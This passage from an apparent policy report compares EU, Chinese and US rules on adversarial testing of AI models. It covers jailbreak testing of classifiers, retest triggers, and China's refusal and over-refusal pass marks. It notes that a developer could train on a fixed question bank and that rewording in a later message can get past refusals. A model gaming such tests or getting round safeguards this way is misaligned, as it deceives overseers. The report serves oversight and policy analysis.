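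| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | Robustness and cybersecurity | Appropriate to the system | Consistent performance throughout the product's life | No set retest |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | 31 categories of risk | Questions from a stored bank | Continuing use of the bank | Overall pass rates only |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and to carry out and document adversarial testing. Systemic risk means large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The people who led the drafting of the related Code of Practice say in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. The supplier of the email assistant would not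 normally be among them if it builds on another company's model.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the European Commission could begin to enforce them only a year later. The Act does not specify how many attacks a test must include or how often tests must be repeated.

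The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, details what developers agree to do if they sign. Signing is voluntary, but CSET considers it attractive because regulators will assume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. However, the Code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

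### Lighter and full evaluations under the Code

The Code divides repeated testing into two levels. Developers run lighter evaluations, which can be automatic, throughout a model's life at trigger points that they choose and justify. The trigger points can depend on time, computing power, the stage of development, the number of users or the tools available to the model. If the results are worrying, the developer tests more broadly or deeply, or begins a full assessment. METR (2025) includes such trigger points in a template that developers can adapt.

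A developer must complete a full assessment before releasing a model, and another whenever it has good reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. That reason can come from new tools, further training, new uses or better evaluation methods. It can also come from a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, so the Hugging Face break-in could oblige OpenAI's competitors to reassess their own models. If a deliberate change to a released model undermines its safety case, the developer must finish the new assessment before customers get the change. It can reuse earlier work that is still valid.

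For its most capable models, the developer must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. This catches gradual changes that no single event would reveal, but the developer can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed. An unchanged model can still become easier to attack as attackers' methods improve, so the Code relies on the lighter evaluations and on monitoring to detect this when the update is skipped.

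Under the Code, the more a safety case depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the developer must test it. If a developer argues that a model with dangerous knowledge of biology is safe to release because classifiers block the relevant requests, it must attack those classifiers thoroughly with up-to-date methods, including jailbreaks. A developer whose model lacks that knowledge could test its classifiers more lightly. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, and testers should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. The developer also needs qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed or an early search fails to find anyone suitable.

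The Code is stricter about repairs than the Act alone. If a developer finds a risk unacceptable, it has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. The Code sets no maximum success rate for attacks, so the developer still decides what counts as acceptable, although it has to justify that decision to the AI Office. After a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer must send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved. It must explain the causes in a later report, including any way someone got around the safeguards.

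The AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Suppliers must make these systems appropriately robust and secure against attempts to manipulate them, and keep them that way throughout their life. The EU has postponed these duties. An assistant that only summarises and sends office email would probably not count as high-risk, but one that ranked job applicants from their emails might.

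### China's numerical pass marks

China's standard for generative AI services took effect on 1 November 2025, according to the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The letters GB/T mark it as a recommended national standard, but regulators can refer to such standards when they enforce binding rules. It builds on an earlier technical document, translated in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. The basic measure in that document is the share of sampled items that contain none of 31 listed risks.

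According to a commercial summary by Tech Jack Solutions, one of the question banks contains at least 500 questions that the service should refuse, and another contains at least 500 legitimate questions. Testers draw 300 from each. The service must refuse at least 95 percent of the first sample (285 questions) and no more than 5 percent of the second (15 questions), so it cannot pass both tests by refusing everything. The EU rules have no comparable numerical limit on over-refusal.

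The percentages make a pass look like stronger evidence than it is. If a service wrongly answers 7 percent of the questions it should refuse, it still has about a 10 percent chance of passing on a random sample of 300 from a very large bank. If the bank is the minimum size, each sample uses 60 percent of it, and the developer could train the model on the questions. The standard ensures some breadth, but stored questions don't adapt when the service refuses, so a service can meet these pass marks and still answer a request it should refuse when the user rewords it in a later message.

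Tech Jack Solutions adds that companies must update their list of banned keywords weekly and use a broader question bank for continuing checks. Weekly updates are more frequent than anything in the EU's Code, although adding a keyword is a much smaller task than running a new search for attacks. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, an English translation of the standard, comes with a warning that the stricter measures may be hard to enforce because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

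### Voluntary tests and state laws in the United States

The US government tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements, which it extended in May 2026. These tests can be deep, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation showed when it attacked ChatGPT Agent. But developers can decline to take part, so the agreements don't guarantee broad, deep or repeated testing across the industry, or proof that flaws have been fixed.

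California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, according to Stelling and colleagues. It is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law could make a promise of monthly tests enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to avoid precise promises. A developer that promises twelve tests a year and runs eleven has plainly broken its framework, but it might be able to run only two without a violation if it had promised "regular" tests instead.

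Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but how much testing they involve will depend on what the auditors examine. If auditors only compare a developer's records with its own policy, a developer that promised very little will pass easily. They would learn more by choosing a sample of past failures, asking for evidence that each repair worked, and repeating some of the attacks on the current version.
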